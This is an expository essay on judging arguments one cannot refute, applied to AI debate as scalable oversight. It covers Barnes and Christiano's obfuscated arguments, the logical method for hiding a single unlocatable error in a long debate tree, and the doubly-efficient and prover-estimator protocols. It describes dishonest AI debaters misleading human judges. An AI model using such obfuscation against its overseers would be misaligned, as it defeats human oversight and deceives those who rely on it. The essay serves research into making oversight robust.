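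The novice has also read the argument, and its contents might be good evidence whatever the novice makes of them. Fantl answers with a case from the philosopher David Christensen. A person solves a logic puzzle correctly, then learns that they have taken a drug that ruins the logical reasoning of 80% of those who take it. They are immune but don't know it. Their reasoning still proves the answer, but they should become much less sure of it, because they have good reason to distrust their own judgement. A novice who reads a technical argument has a similar reason.

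Fantl argues that this need not undermine the novice's own evidence just as badly, because people can be competent with one kind of evidence and not with another. Someone who can't assess climate data may still be able to tell that climate scientists agree, and can know from their testimony that the planet is warming. If a contrarian then presents a scientific case in which this person can't find a flaw, they have reason to distrust their reading of that case but not their grasp of the testimony. As a test, Fantl suggests asking whether a kind of evidence could give the person knowledge on its own.

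He admits that this doesn't explain why we may reject trick proofs in arithmetic, since most people are competent in elementary algebra. Novices can also lose their knowledge. In another of his examples, a surgeon tells a patient that a bone in their wrist is broken. The patient later sees the X-ray on a company doctor's desk, with the note "No visible fracture", and can't see one either. The patient can't read X-rays, but no longer knows that the bone is broken, because an X-ray like this would be surprising if it were broken. If the patient had been certain beforehand that the company doctor would produce such evidence whether or not the bone was broken, the evidence should hardly have changed their mind. The same applies to the argument of an AI consultant assigned to defend an answer whether or not it is correct.

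Ballantyne objects that this should give a thoughtful amateur little comfort. The amateur can reason that an expert who found no flaw would have to reconsider, and that not having done the work is a poor excuse for staying confident. He thinks a reader is entitled to dismiss an article on smoking by industry-funded scientists because the reader knows what medical researchers agree on and who paid for the article. Fantl answers that the amateur can presume an expert would find the flaw, but he concedes that an amateur who learns that the experts have failed too may no longer know that the conclusion is false. This concession matters a great deal for AI, because the novice's confidence then depends on somebody being able to see what is wrong, and nobody can presume this when an AI gives an argument that no human expert can fault.

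### The dogmatism paradox

If people may dismiss an argument because they know its conclusion is false, it can seem that they may dismiss all future evidence against anything they know. Saul Kripke noticed this problem, and Gilbert Harman published it in 1973. Simpson examines its premises in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone* (2024). The reasoning runs as follows, with an example Harman used.

1. I know that Tom stole the book.
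2. If Tom stole the book, any evidence that he didn't is misleading, because it points away from the truth.
3. So I know that any evidence that Tom didn't steal the book is misleading.
4. I should disregard evidence that I know to be misleading.
5. So I should disregard any future evidence that Tom didn't steal the book.

The conclusion is absurd, since a reliable witness might testify tomorrow that Tom was in another city. Step 4 relies on the principle that a person who knows some evidence is misleading may disregard it. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio named this principle Entitlement, and Fantl has since adopted the name.

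Harman's solution is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. After hearing the witness, I may no longer know that Tom stole the book, and so no longer know that the testimony is misleading. Lasonen-Aarnio replies that some evidence is too weak to destroy knowledge. Suppose someone thinks they may have glimpsed Tom elsewhere that day. I still know that he is guilty, but I should presumably become slightly less sure. If so, I ought to take account of evidence I know to be misleading, which contradicts Entitlement.

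Simpson avoids this by rejecting step 3. Elena knows from her teacher that there is an exam tomorrow. She also realises that if her trustworthy friend Bobbie told her it had been cancelled, she couldn't reasonably dismiss this. So she knows that there is an exam without being in a position to know that all possible evidence against it is misleading. This seems right about most everyday knowledge, which one can rely on without being able to settle in advance what to make of everything one might hear.

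Kripke and John Hawthorne raised a further difficulty, which Salow (2024) takes up in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*. Harman explains why I shouldn't ignore the witness after hearing the testimony, but not why I shouldn't avoid the witness beforehand, or take a pill that would prevent me from changing my mind, while I still know that Tom is guilty. Salow discusses a football fan who reads in the *Times* that Arsenal won and wonders whether to avoid the *Guardian*, in case it reports something else. The fan would normally expect both papers to report a win, and so has no reason to avoid the *Guardian*. If the fan thinks it might report a defeat, Salow holds that avoiding it makes sense only if that would be the better choice supposing it makes a difference. But avoiding the paper would make a difference only if it contained strong evidence of a defeat, and in that case Arsenal may well have lost.

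Fantl keeps Entitlement. He thinks that people should act on the decisive reasons they know, so someone who knows that a glass contains petrol should refuse to drink from it. If an argument is misleading, that is normally a decisive reason not to let it change one's mind. Fantl agrees with Harman that new evidence can destroy knowledge. If enough respected historians testified that George Washington was not the first president of the United States, people who had known that he was would have to reconsider. But before the historians spoke, those people would seem to have a reason not to listen. Kripke and Hawthorne raised this difficulty.

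High stakes make Entitlement harder to accept. Jessica Brown describes a surgeon who knows that a patient's left kidney has to come out but should still check the records before operating. Fantl finds it absurd to say that a ship is seaworthy but that one had better check whether it is. He suggests that higher stakes may raise the amount of support that knowledge requires. The official doesn't need to settle this disagreement, because a 1% chance that the bridge will fail is a good reason to test it, whether or not being 99% sure amounts to knowledge.

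### Learning to distrust persuasive arguments

The blogger Scott Alexander reached much the same position as Fantl from experience, in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). As a young reader of pseudohistory, Alexander found Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* obviously correct, then the rebuttals, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. This ended when Alexander read other cranks, whose theories seemed just as well proven but each traced the story of Noah's flood to a different source: the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation, or giant waves from a meteor strike. Alexander concluded, "I am obviously just gullible in the field of ancient history", and decided to believe professors of archaeology and ignore arguments against them, however good they sounded.

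Comparing the cranks was clever because it gives some evidence of how often a reader misses errors, even if the reader never learns which theory is true. If four incompatible theories all seem proven, at least three of the arguments are misleading. The official could try this by asking the AI for its best argument that the bridge can't carry the trams. If that argument also seems faultless, at least one of the two is misleading in a way the official can't see, and finding no errors in the original forty steps gives the official little reason to trust their conclusion.

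Since false arguments of this kind sound just as convincing as true ones, Alexander thinks the right response to a convincing one is to "ignore it and stick with my prior", the opinion one already held. Alexander defends cautious doctors on the same grounds, after once hearing someone complain that doctors ignore the most exciting new studies and, almost immediately afterward, that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong.

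### A judge with no answer of their own

Sticking with a prior opinion is good advice only for someone whose opinion is worth keeping. The pupil knows that 2 is not 1, and Alexander could rely on the archaeologists. The official doesn't know whether the bridge can carry trams, which is why they asked. Fantl's main conclusion doesn't apply to the official, because it is about whether existing knowledge survives an argument one can't refute. Judges in scalable oversight are usually in the official's position, because an AI's help is most valuable on questions that the judge can't already answer.

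Another of Fantl's conclusions does apply to the official. If a misleading argument could easily seem flawless to someone, the argument can't by itself give that person knowledge of its conclusion. He imagines a student in a first class on advanced mathematics who follows a proof that uses unfamiliar rules of inference. The student can know that the theorem is true, but from the professor's word, perhaps backed by a textbook, and not from finding the proof convincing. By the same reasoning, the official doesn't have to accept the forty steps just because they can't refute them. They also can't conclude that the bridge is unsafe, so they need other evidence to decide about the trams.

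The official may have less reason to rely on the AI's word than the student has to rely on the professor's. The student can rely on the professor because there is little disagreement about basic proofs, and because people learn to judge testimony by living among others who give it. But that skill has limits, and Fantl mentions a 2016 report by the Stanford History Education Group, whose researchers were surprised by how badly students at every level from middle school to college judged online sources. Most officials have far less practice judging AI systems than judging people, and a system that has been reliable on modern bridges may not be reliable on a very old one.

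An official may still know enough to do what the pupil did. Suppose the AI's method of calculation would also have rated as safe a bridge that engineers had to close because it was failing. Then something is wrong with the method, and the official doesn't have to find out what. This check only helps if the official has a similar case with a known answer, and a method that gets one such case right could still get the next one wrong.

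### When refusal becomes an excuse

People can easily abuse a rule that lets them dismiss arguments they can't answer. Those who deny global warming, for example, feel sure that they are right and can use the rule to dismiss a climate scientist's argument. Fantl replies that his principle covers only people who actually know, and that people can misapply any conditional. You shouldn't shoot if the gun is loaded, and that remains true even though people sometimes wrongly believe a gun is empty. This is a fair defence of the principle, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether they know something or only think they do, a task Fantl leaves to the rest of epistemology.

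Michael Veber treats the paradox as a question about which policy inquirers should adopt, and recommends "following the argument wherever it leads". That would be a good corrective for people who overestimate what they know. It is much riskier for novices, since it would have led the young Alexander to accept Velikovsky's view, then his critics' view, and then Velikovsky's again. Believing only the arguments in which one finds no flaw doesn't solve the problem either. Fantl points out that people tend to see flaws in even sound arguments against their beliefs, so an apparent flaw may justify little extra confidence that the argument is misleading.

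Refusing to be moved by an argument also makes it harder to talk to the person who offered it. Miriam Schleifer McCormick suggests treating a friend's belief in a conspiracy theory somewhat like a troubling emotion, by attending to what caused it. Fantl agrees that this can work, but finds it hard to do without deceiving or patronising the friend, who wants an answer to each point. Someone who attends only to why the friend believes the theory also won't notice if the friend is right about one of the points.

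Refusal is reasonable if the person still has some other way to find out that they are wrong. Alexander ignores clever books about ancient history but would presumably change views if the archaeologists did. This works only because other people still take strange arguments seriously, and Alexander acknowledges that only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is false. An official who rejects every argument they can't follow, and consults nobody else, will learn nothing from a more capable AI, even when it correctly warns that a bridge is about to fail. But an official unpersuaded by the forty steps can still have engineers drive loaded lorries across the bridge and measure how far it bends.

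## Arguments whose errors cannot be located

A pupil who sees a proof that 1 = 2 knows that it contains an error before finding one. An AI in a debate can be in the same position, but it also has to convince a judge who lacks its knowledge. Suppose one AI gives a forty-step argument that an old bridge can carry trams. A second AI, which has learned from the records of thousands of old bridges to recognise those that will fail under trams, correctly judges that this one will. It concludes that at least one step must be wrong but can't tell which. The first AI can't tell either, so this is an obfuscated argument.

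Barnes and Christiano encountered arguments of this kind in 2020, when they had people act out the debates that Irving and colleagues had proposed for AI. An honest AI that knows an argument is flawed must still find the flaw to win by exposing it.

### People debating physics problems

The debaters in these experiments knew a good deal of physics, and the judges, recruited online, knew little. The first judges were often inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the researchers introduced a screening test. To pass, a judge had to answer all five questions on attention and critical reasoning correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the harder problems in the debates would be beyond them. One debate question asked what happens to the water level when icebergs melt if they have different things inside them, such as an air bubble.

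At first, dishonest debaters did well with ordinary tricks. They either evaded criticism or claimed that the real flaw was in the other side's argument. The researchers responded by structuring the debates. Each debater supported an answer with several smaller claims, the other debater could object to those claims, and one disputed claim became the subject of the next round. Whoever won the last round won the debate. A debater lost a few points for choosing the subject, but an honest debater could win them back by reaching a real mistake.

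Another trick was to use words ambiguously. Barnes told Filan that one debater used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice in one part of an argument and the ice plus its air bubble in another. To prevent this, the researchers let the opponent ask what a debater had meant by a statement when making it, before knowing where the debate would go. With an AI debater, the opponent could question a copy saved at that moment. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer.

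Barnes and Christiano thought these changes fixed the problems they addressed, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They published three examples, about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each example is a tree with a false answer at the top. Below it are smaller questions whose answers should together establish it, and each of those answers depends on further questions in the same way. In one tree, the false answer "It speeds up" follows if the answers to two questions are both yes. A tree contains an error if some answer doesn't follow from those below it, or if one of the dishonest answers is clearly worse than the honest one.

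In these three trees, the honest debater couldn't tell at the early forks which half contained the mistake. There seemed to be no easy way to find it without looking at every point in the tree. The researchers also saw the tactic in unstructured debates, but it was harder to tell how much it helped there because a dishonest debater had many other ways to cause confusion.

### How to build one without knowing where the error is

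A debater can construct such an argument without knowing where its error is. Barnes and Christiano give a general method that starts from any answer, true or false. The debater picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it makes the wrong answer easier to support. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each of those two claims by the same method. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that a false conclusion follows easily.

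In formal logic, we can show exactly where the error goes. Let F be the false claim that the bridge can carry trams. The debater picks a proposition A with a 50% chance of being true, such as "the piers stand on rock", and makes two claims.

1. A
2. A implies F

Together, claims 1 and 2 imply F. In logic, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, claim 2 is false if the piers stand on rock, and claim 1 is false if they don't. So exactly one of the claims is wrong, but an opponent who doesn't know what the piers stand on can't say which.

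If the opponent challenges claim 1, the debater picks another 50% proposition, B, and splits the claim in two. If the opponent challenges claim 2, the debater does the same with a proposition C. The complete argument then has four parts:

- 1.1: B implies A
- 1.2: (B implies A) implies A
- 2.1: C implies (A implies F)
- 2.2: (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F)

Claim 1.1 means that A is true or B is false, and claim 1.2 means that A is true or B is true. Since B is either true or false, the two claims together establish A. Claims 2.1 and 2.2 establish "A implies F" in the same way, first assuming that C is true and then that it is false.

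Suppose A is true. Then 1.1 and 1.2 are both true, but "A implies F" is false, so the error must be in the other half of the argument. If C is true, 2.1 is false, and if C is false, 2.2 is false. Now suppose A is false. Then "A implies F" is true, and so are 2.1 and 2.2. If B is true, 1.1 is false, and if B is false, 1.2 is false. The table shows all the possibilities.

| A | B | C | The only false claim |
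|---|---|---|---|
| True | Either | True | 2.1 |
| True | Either | False | 2.2 |
| False | True | Either | 1.1 |
| False | False | Either | 1.2 |

If the three propositions are independent, each of the four claims has a 25% chance of being the false one.

The debater could have defended A with the simpler claims "B" and "B implies A", but if A were true and B false, this would add a false claim to a half of the argument that had been sound. The more complicated pair always splits a true claim into two true ones, and a false claim into one true and one false, so the number of errors stays at one however many times the debater repeats the step.

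After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 claims at the ends of its branches, and exactly one is false. Each amounts to the claim that at least one of ten propositions is true. Since each proposition has a 50% chance of being true, each claim has a 99.9% chance. A judge who checks ten claims at random finds the error about 1% of the time. The debater needs to prepare only ten propositions, not the whole argument, because a single debate follows only one branch.

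In the 2018 example about counting primes, Bob always knew which half contained the false count. Here he has to guess at each step, and his chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

### "Something here is wrong"

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes. These primes are extremely hard to find, but a fast test can show that a number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself.

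Alice correctly says that the number has prime factors smaller than itself, because the test shows that it isn't prime. She then proves in two steps that the test is reliable, showing that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test always identifies non-prime numbers correctly. Bob says that the number has no such factors. He picks a number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. He chooses X so that, as far as either of them can tell, the factors are equally likely to be on either side.

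At least one of Bob's claims must be false, but Alice can't say which. If she could always tell, she could do so on narrower and narrower ranges until she had factored the number. She can only say that something in Bob's argument is wrong, because her own argument is good, and Bob can say the same about hers. If the judge asks them to expand their arguments, every step of Alice's that the judge examines will be correct, and so will almost every step of Bob's, unless the judge happens to reach a range that contains a factor.

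Barnes and Christiano point out that this example is too easy. Alice might persuade the judge that finding a mistake in a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. Bob's failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence for her proof, but her failure to find a factor would be no evidence for his claim. The judge could also learn to distrust any argument that depends on a problem known to be hard. Alice's proof is also fairly short, so a patient judge could have someone check all of it.

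A long argument in physics or engineering may contain no such clue. Imagine two debates about the bridge. In one, all forty steps are sound, and a dishonest opponent claims to know that one is wrong but can't say which. In the other, one step is wrong, and an honest opponent makes the same claim. In both, the first AI replies that each step is very likely correct and that its opponent hasn't found a mistake. If such exchanges are equally common with sound and flawed arguments, they are no evidence of whether an argument is sound.

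No simple rule gives the right result in both debates. If the official sides with the opponent whenever it insists there is an error, a dishonest AI can defeat any long argument, however good. If the official accepts every argument in which the opponent can't locate an error, a dishonest AI can win with an obfuscated one.

The official could still distinguish the two cases if they knew whether the opponent would have found an error if there had been one. But an honest AI defending a sound argument may not be able to convince the official that the opponent would have found it. The AI may not know how hard an error would be to find, or it may know only from experience with many similar arguments that it can't show the official. The official would then have no better grounds than before for believing premise 2, the claim that an examination would probably have found an error.

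### Possible signs of an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano compared their dishonest trees with honest ones and found that honest arguments could also be long and depend on every step, so these features may not be enough to identify an obfuscated argument. One honest tree had around 30 points when less than half of it was written out. Another, about three icebergs, had more than 20 when only one of its branches had reached a claim simple enough to judge.

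In the honest tree with around 30 points, the largest disagreement about a claim at the end of a branch was over whether its probability was nearly 100% or 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on such claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. Small doubts add up. If 30 independent claims each have a 96% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is only 29%. A dishonest critic can therefore make a sound argument look weak without calling any part of it implausible.

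Another possible sign is an unnatural structure, though an honest argument may have one too. An honest debater could object that nobody would really come to believe the answer by such a roundabout route. The same objection could apply to an honest physicist, who often solves a problem with shortcuts and a feel for which approach will work. In a debate, the physicist has to either justify those shortcuts to a judge who lacks that feel or make a longer argument without them, so the argument no longer resembles the reasoning behind it.

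The way an opponent spreads its doubts doesn't reveal much either. A reader of the post noticed that, in the example of the ball, the honest debater had doubted every part of the argument about equally. That is the right response for an honest debater who knows there is an error and has no idea where, but a dishonest critic of a sound argument can easily imitate it.

The same reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the argument was suspicious. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the reasons for suspicion might be hard to defend. They might be no more than a feeling, from having solved many physics problems, that this approach would get messy. In the interview with Filan, she gave the example of a debater who has learned that analysing a problem in terms of energy usually works better than analysing it in terms of forces.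 The opponent can claim the opposite experience. To settle this, the debaters would have to go back through all the problems they had learned from, which they are unlikely to remember in enough detail.

Barnes thought she might notice something odd about an argument in mechanics, but said she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like in quantum physics. A judge who knows little about a subject always has the second problem. Even if an expert finds an argument suspicious, this doesn't help the judge unless the expert can explain why.

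### What debaters of limited ability can establish

Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments, in language the judge can understand, before the debate begins. The honest debater could then quote any passage that lacked support, and the dishonest one would have to produce the supporting sentences. The reply was that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out. Debate was originally hoped to work for far larger arguments too.

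Barnes and Christiano extended the 2018 result about PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long, but both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. If the debaters can solve only the problems in P, those that a computer can solve in a reasonable time, Barnes and Christiano say that a judge can trust only conclusions in MA. In MA, which is named for Merlin and Arthur, Merlin provides a written proof of reasonable length, and Arthur checks it in a reasonable time, using some random choices. MA is close to NP, the class for a judge with one AI and no opponent.

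A judge can trust roughly those arguments that the AIs could write out and have checked in full, which may be far longer than a person could read. An AI model trained to imitate human judgement could easily check all 1,024 claims in the ten-round example, but forty rounds of splitting would produce about a trillion. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may help with arguments too large for an unaided person, as long as the arguments are small compared with the computation used to train the AIs. But they believe that many important decisions depend on arguments too large or too fragile to verify this way.

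Writing everything out takes a lot of work even when it is possible. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains that an AI that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. In an ordinary debate, a critic could pick out one function, and the judge might only have to check which version of a software library was installed.

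How much a judge needs to check also depends on how easily a single error can overturn the conclusion. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI that defends an assumption by claiming that most of the 99 published papers on a topic are correct and support it. If the AI cites exactly 50 papers, one bad paper would eliminate the majority, so its opponent must check all 50.

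Li and colleagues also proved a limit that holds under any rules of debate, provided the debaters can learn how people would judge a claim only by asking them. Suppose even the best argument for a conclusion splits every claim into two that must both hold, and continues for ten levels. Any method with a reasonable chance of finding an error then needs on the order of 1,024 human judgements. Debaters who understood how those judgements were related might do better, as Bob did with the primes.

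Like human experts, an AI could know a great deal that it can't establish under these limits. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident of many more claims than they could prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time. An engineer who has inspected hundreds of bridges may be right to distrust a new one at first sight, based on concepts that experience has shown to be reliable. But if someone argues that the bridge is safe through a long chain of elementary claims, those concepts may not help the engineer find the faulty claim.

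Amplification, a form of scalable oversight related to debate, has the same problem. An AI splits a question into smaller ones, copies of the AI answer them, and the AI combines the answers. If some of the smaller questions are beyond the AI's ability, the final answer may be wrong. Barnes says that it isn't always possible to tell such a case from one with well-chosen questions and a correct answer without going through all the smaller questions.

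### How much the 2020 experiments establish

The logical construction proves that obfuscated arguments can exist whenever a debater can find enough suitable propositions whose truth the opponent doesn't know. It doesn't show how often a debater can do this in a real subject and in natural-sounding language, which is an empirical question. The evidence from 2020 consists of examples. Barnes and Christiano say such arguments are possible, as far as they can tell, for all the physics questions they studied. But they don't report how many debates they ran, how often an honest debater failed to find the error, or how often a judge accepted a false answer as a result.

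When a reader asked whether other experts had seen the transcripts and tried to find the errors, Barnes answered "not systematically". She told Filan that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can in general produce arguments whose errors can't be located. The researchers had come up with several such arguments and, after looking them over, judged that someone could become good at producing them with practice. This made her pessimistic about debate, but she didn't think other people should necessarily be convinced. *Writeup*, an earlier account of the project, explains that the researchers were by then working mostly among themselves, not with outside groups of judges and debaters.

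A few people who know each other's methods may be unusually good or bad at finding each other's mistakes. The honest debaters may also have missed better arguments for the true answers, ones that didn't depend on every step because they used several independent lines of evidence. But Barnes suggested that people might not be naturally good at building obfuscated arguments and that AI systems might be better at it. If so, the experiments understate the problem.

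Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in these experiments, and take this as a sign that debaters are likely to use it in some settings. The experiments are a good reason to take the problem seriously, but they can't show how often players would discover obfuscation, because the researchers were looking for ways to break the rules of debate and there is no count of debates.

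Later work has done little to fill the gap. In a 2025 research agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked for more experiments with people. AISI's *Cognitive Science* invited small trials to improve the design of such studies, citing the flaws found in 2020. According to AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, researchers still needed to create a set of debate questions on which a dishonest AI could successfully use obfuscation. Without such a set, a researcher who finds that debate works well can't tell whether the debaters overcame obfuscation or never faced it.

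Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, observe that earlier experiments with AI debaters hadn't addressed obfuscation. They trained two copies of a language model to follow rules designed to prevent it, and the copies didn't learn to reason truthfully. But each copy had only about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and sometimes failed to state a valid probability. The questions were also about a written passage, so a debater could often settle a disputed claim by checking the passage. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether capable AIs could hide errors from each other in a long technical argument.

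No published experiment appears to have measured how often an equally able opponent fails to find the error in an argument built this way. In a direct test, one group of experts would write long arguments for true and false answers, and a second, equally skilled group would search them for errors. The experimenters would tell the second group which answers were false, because an honest opponent in a debate may know that an answer is false and still be unable to find the mistake in the argument for it.

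## Debate rules that guard against hidden errors

In the debate about the bridge, the second AI knew that one of the forty steps was wrong, but it lost only because the rules required it to say which one and it couldn't. Theorists have since changed the rules so that a dishonest AI no longer benefits from an error that nobody can locate, but the new rules have drawbacks for honest AIs too.

### Writing out the whole argument

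An early rule change was cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano introduced in *Writeup* after debaters had exploited ambiguous words. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) generalizes it by letting the judge and both debaters question copies of either debater that can't communicate with each other. With a language model, this only requires starting a new conversation without the earlier messages. A dishonest AI then has to stay consistent without knowing what its copies have said. The judge may also read only selected parts of the exchange.

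These powers make a very simple debate possible. Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the step is right, Alice wins; otherwise Bob does. An obfuscated argument doesn't help Alice, because she has to write every step in a form that a person could judge, and Bob can go through the steps one by one until he finds the error.

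Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras call this doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. An honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Following a researcher's plan, Alice finds the relevant studies, excludes any with clear methodological flaws and keeps only randomised trials that lasted at least six weeks. People may disagree about what counts as a clear flaw, so Alice estimates how likely a person is to see one in a given study, say 75%. If Bob disputes her estimate, human raters examine that study, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

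The number of ratings needed depends on how much small errors in these probabilities can affect the final answer. If shifting every such probability by one percentage point can shift the probability of the final answer by at most K points, the number of ratings grows with K². With K = 1, the rules in the paper require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. If an argument depends on every step, K can be as large as the number of steps, and asking people about each step would take fewer ratings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' result that debate takes fewer ratings applies only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps.

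Doubly-efficient debate also covers only problems for which Alice can write out an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this work, explains that this limit matters because an AI may have learned a shortcut during training for answering a question in a few steps, while an argument that people could check might be as long as all the text the AI learned from.

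The natural remedy is to expand only the step in dispute. If Alice's short argument has 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person could judge, she has to write 2,000 steps instead of a million. But Bob now has to choose which step to dispute from among steps that no person can judge. If he doesn't know which one is wrong, Alice can again hide an error in an obfuscated argument.

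The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she claims to have answered. Suppose she claims that none of a thousand ranges contains a prime factor of a huge number. Bob can choose two large primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. Since he knows the factors, he can expose a false answer. This works only if Bob can create such questions and the copy can't tell them from real ones. The post describes a cryptography problem for which creating them is infeasible. A reader also objected that the copy could say it didn't know. The reply conceded that the researchers didn't know how to make the scheme work, but said they had a better one.

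### Making the first AI find the mistake

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, makes and defends a claim. Bob, the estimator, only states probabilities and no longer has to choose a step to attack. In the July 2026 revision, the debate runs as follows.

1. Alice gives an answer, such as "the bridge can carry trams", and Bob states how likely he thinks this is.
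2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She also splits the claim into a few sub-claims that together settle it.
3. Bob states how likely each combination of true and false sub-claims is.
4. A random draw selects one of these combinations, using Bob's own probabilities. The result shows whether the main claim would be true or false in that case, and Alice is scored on her prediction.
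5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate returns to move 2 with Bob's probability for that sub-claim.
6. At the last level, a person judges the sub-claim, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

Alice's score in each round is proportional to

a(v − p),

where p is the probability in dispute and v is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. The value of a is 1 if Alice called p too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she called it about right. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also receives a starting reward, which is larger on average the more probability Bob gives to her answer.

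Suppose Alice offers four sub-claims, all of which must be true for her main claim to hold, and both AIs know that one is false but not which. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to name one, and would have been wrong three times out of four. Under the new rules, he can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This gives each sub-claim a 75% chance of being true and the main claim a 0% chance. If Alice picks a sub-claim and calls 75% too low, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she calls 75% too high.

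Previously, Alice won if Bob couldn't find the error in her argument. Now she has to find a mistake in his probabilities, and if neither AI can find a flaw, the judge doesn't accept her claim. So the judge no longer relies on premise 2 of the official's reasoning, which treated a failed search for errors as evidence that there were none.

Bob can't win just by doubting everything. Suppose the bridge is safe, but Bob gives that only a 10% probability. If he then admits that the sub-claims are almost certainly true, he contradicts himself and Alice gains. If he doubts them too, she picks the one he underrates most, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim a person can judge. The stakes rise each round so that Bob loses more if he is caught late than he gained earlier.

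This depends on the two AIs knowing the same things. A reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plainer announcement of the protocol, asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. In the example with four sub-claims, she could choose one she knew to be true, call 75% too low and gain 0.25 every time. Irving answered that the protocol assumes similar debaters, such as two copies of one model, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob couldn't defend against.

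Another reader, Charlie Steiner, asked about systematic human bias. If people tend to reject claims with a negative tone, Alice could exploit this by choosing how to phrase the sub-claims. Bob would then have to disagree with the human judge or contradict his own earlier probabilities. Irving agreed that this is a serious problem and said it may require other protocols.

### Honest arguments that are too fragile

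An honest Alice can also lose. Suppose her argument has 100 sub-claims, all true and all necessary. Bob says that exactly one is false but he can't tell which, so he gives the main claim a probability of zero and each sub-claim a probability of 99%. Alice can correctly object that 99% is too low for any sub-claim she picks, but she gains only 0.01 because Bob is off by only one percentage point. Bob would say the same, correctly, about an argument that did have one false sub-claim.

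Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable, so that small errors in individual sub-claims don't change the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the main answer is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. An argument that needs all 100 of its sub-claims has a ρ of 100, because if exactly one answer, picked at random, is wrong each time, each answer is wrong only 1% of the time but the conclusion is wrong every time.

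They prove two main results about a debate with d levels. The first is that if Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable at every level, she can earn an average of at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

by being honest, whatever Bob does. The second is that, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that limits her average reward to about this amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. So if she can make stable arguments, she does best by giving correct answers. The second result doesn't require stability, which means that a dishonest Alice can't escape by making her argument fragile. Instability costs the judge some true answers, but it doesn't make the judge accept more false ones.

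The results concern Alice's average reward over many questions, so the judge may still accept a false answer to a particular question. The second result shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The proof builds this strategy by repeatedly correcting Bob's probabilities using the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that nobody could run this procedure, because finding those answers would take far too much computation. The bound on how large Bob must be also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. This factor is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

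The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong. The preprint defined stability by how much each sub-claim's probability could change given the truth of other sub-claims, whereas the corrected definition uses each sub-claim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who co-wrote the revised paper, found and fixed the error.

How much the protocol helps depends on how often honest AIs can find stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving argue that honest AIs can do this whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, because the majority of the pieces can be right even if some are wrong. But the judge needs some reason to think the evidence is independent, since five measurements of the bridge with the same faulty gauge are little better than one.

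In a comment on the announcement, Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She pointed out that a judge could always avoid accepting them by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem she had described in 2020 was how to avoid accepting them without rejecting honest arguments with the same structure, and she didn't think the protocol solved the examples from that time. She also found the paper's title, which mentions avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading. Irving agreed with her comment.

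Barnes's objection seems right about arguments that need every step, such as most mathematical proofs. Under the corrected definition, splitting a proof into two halves that must both hold has a ρ of 2. After ten levels, ρ^d is 2^10, or 1,024, the number of claims at the ends of the branches, so the protocol saves no work compared with checking them all. But its guarantee against dishonest arguments is still valuable, because a judge who knows only that Bob found no error has no such protection.

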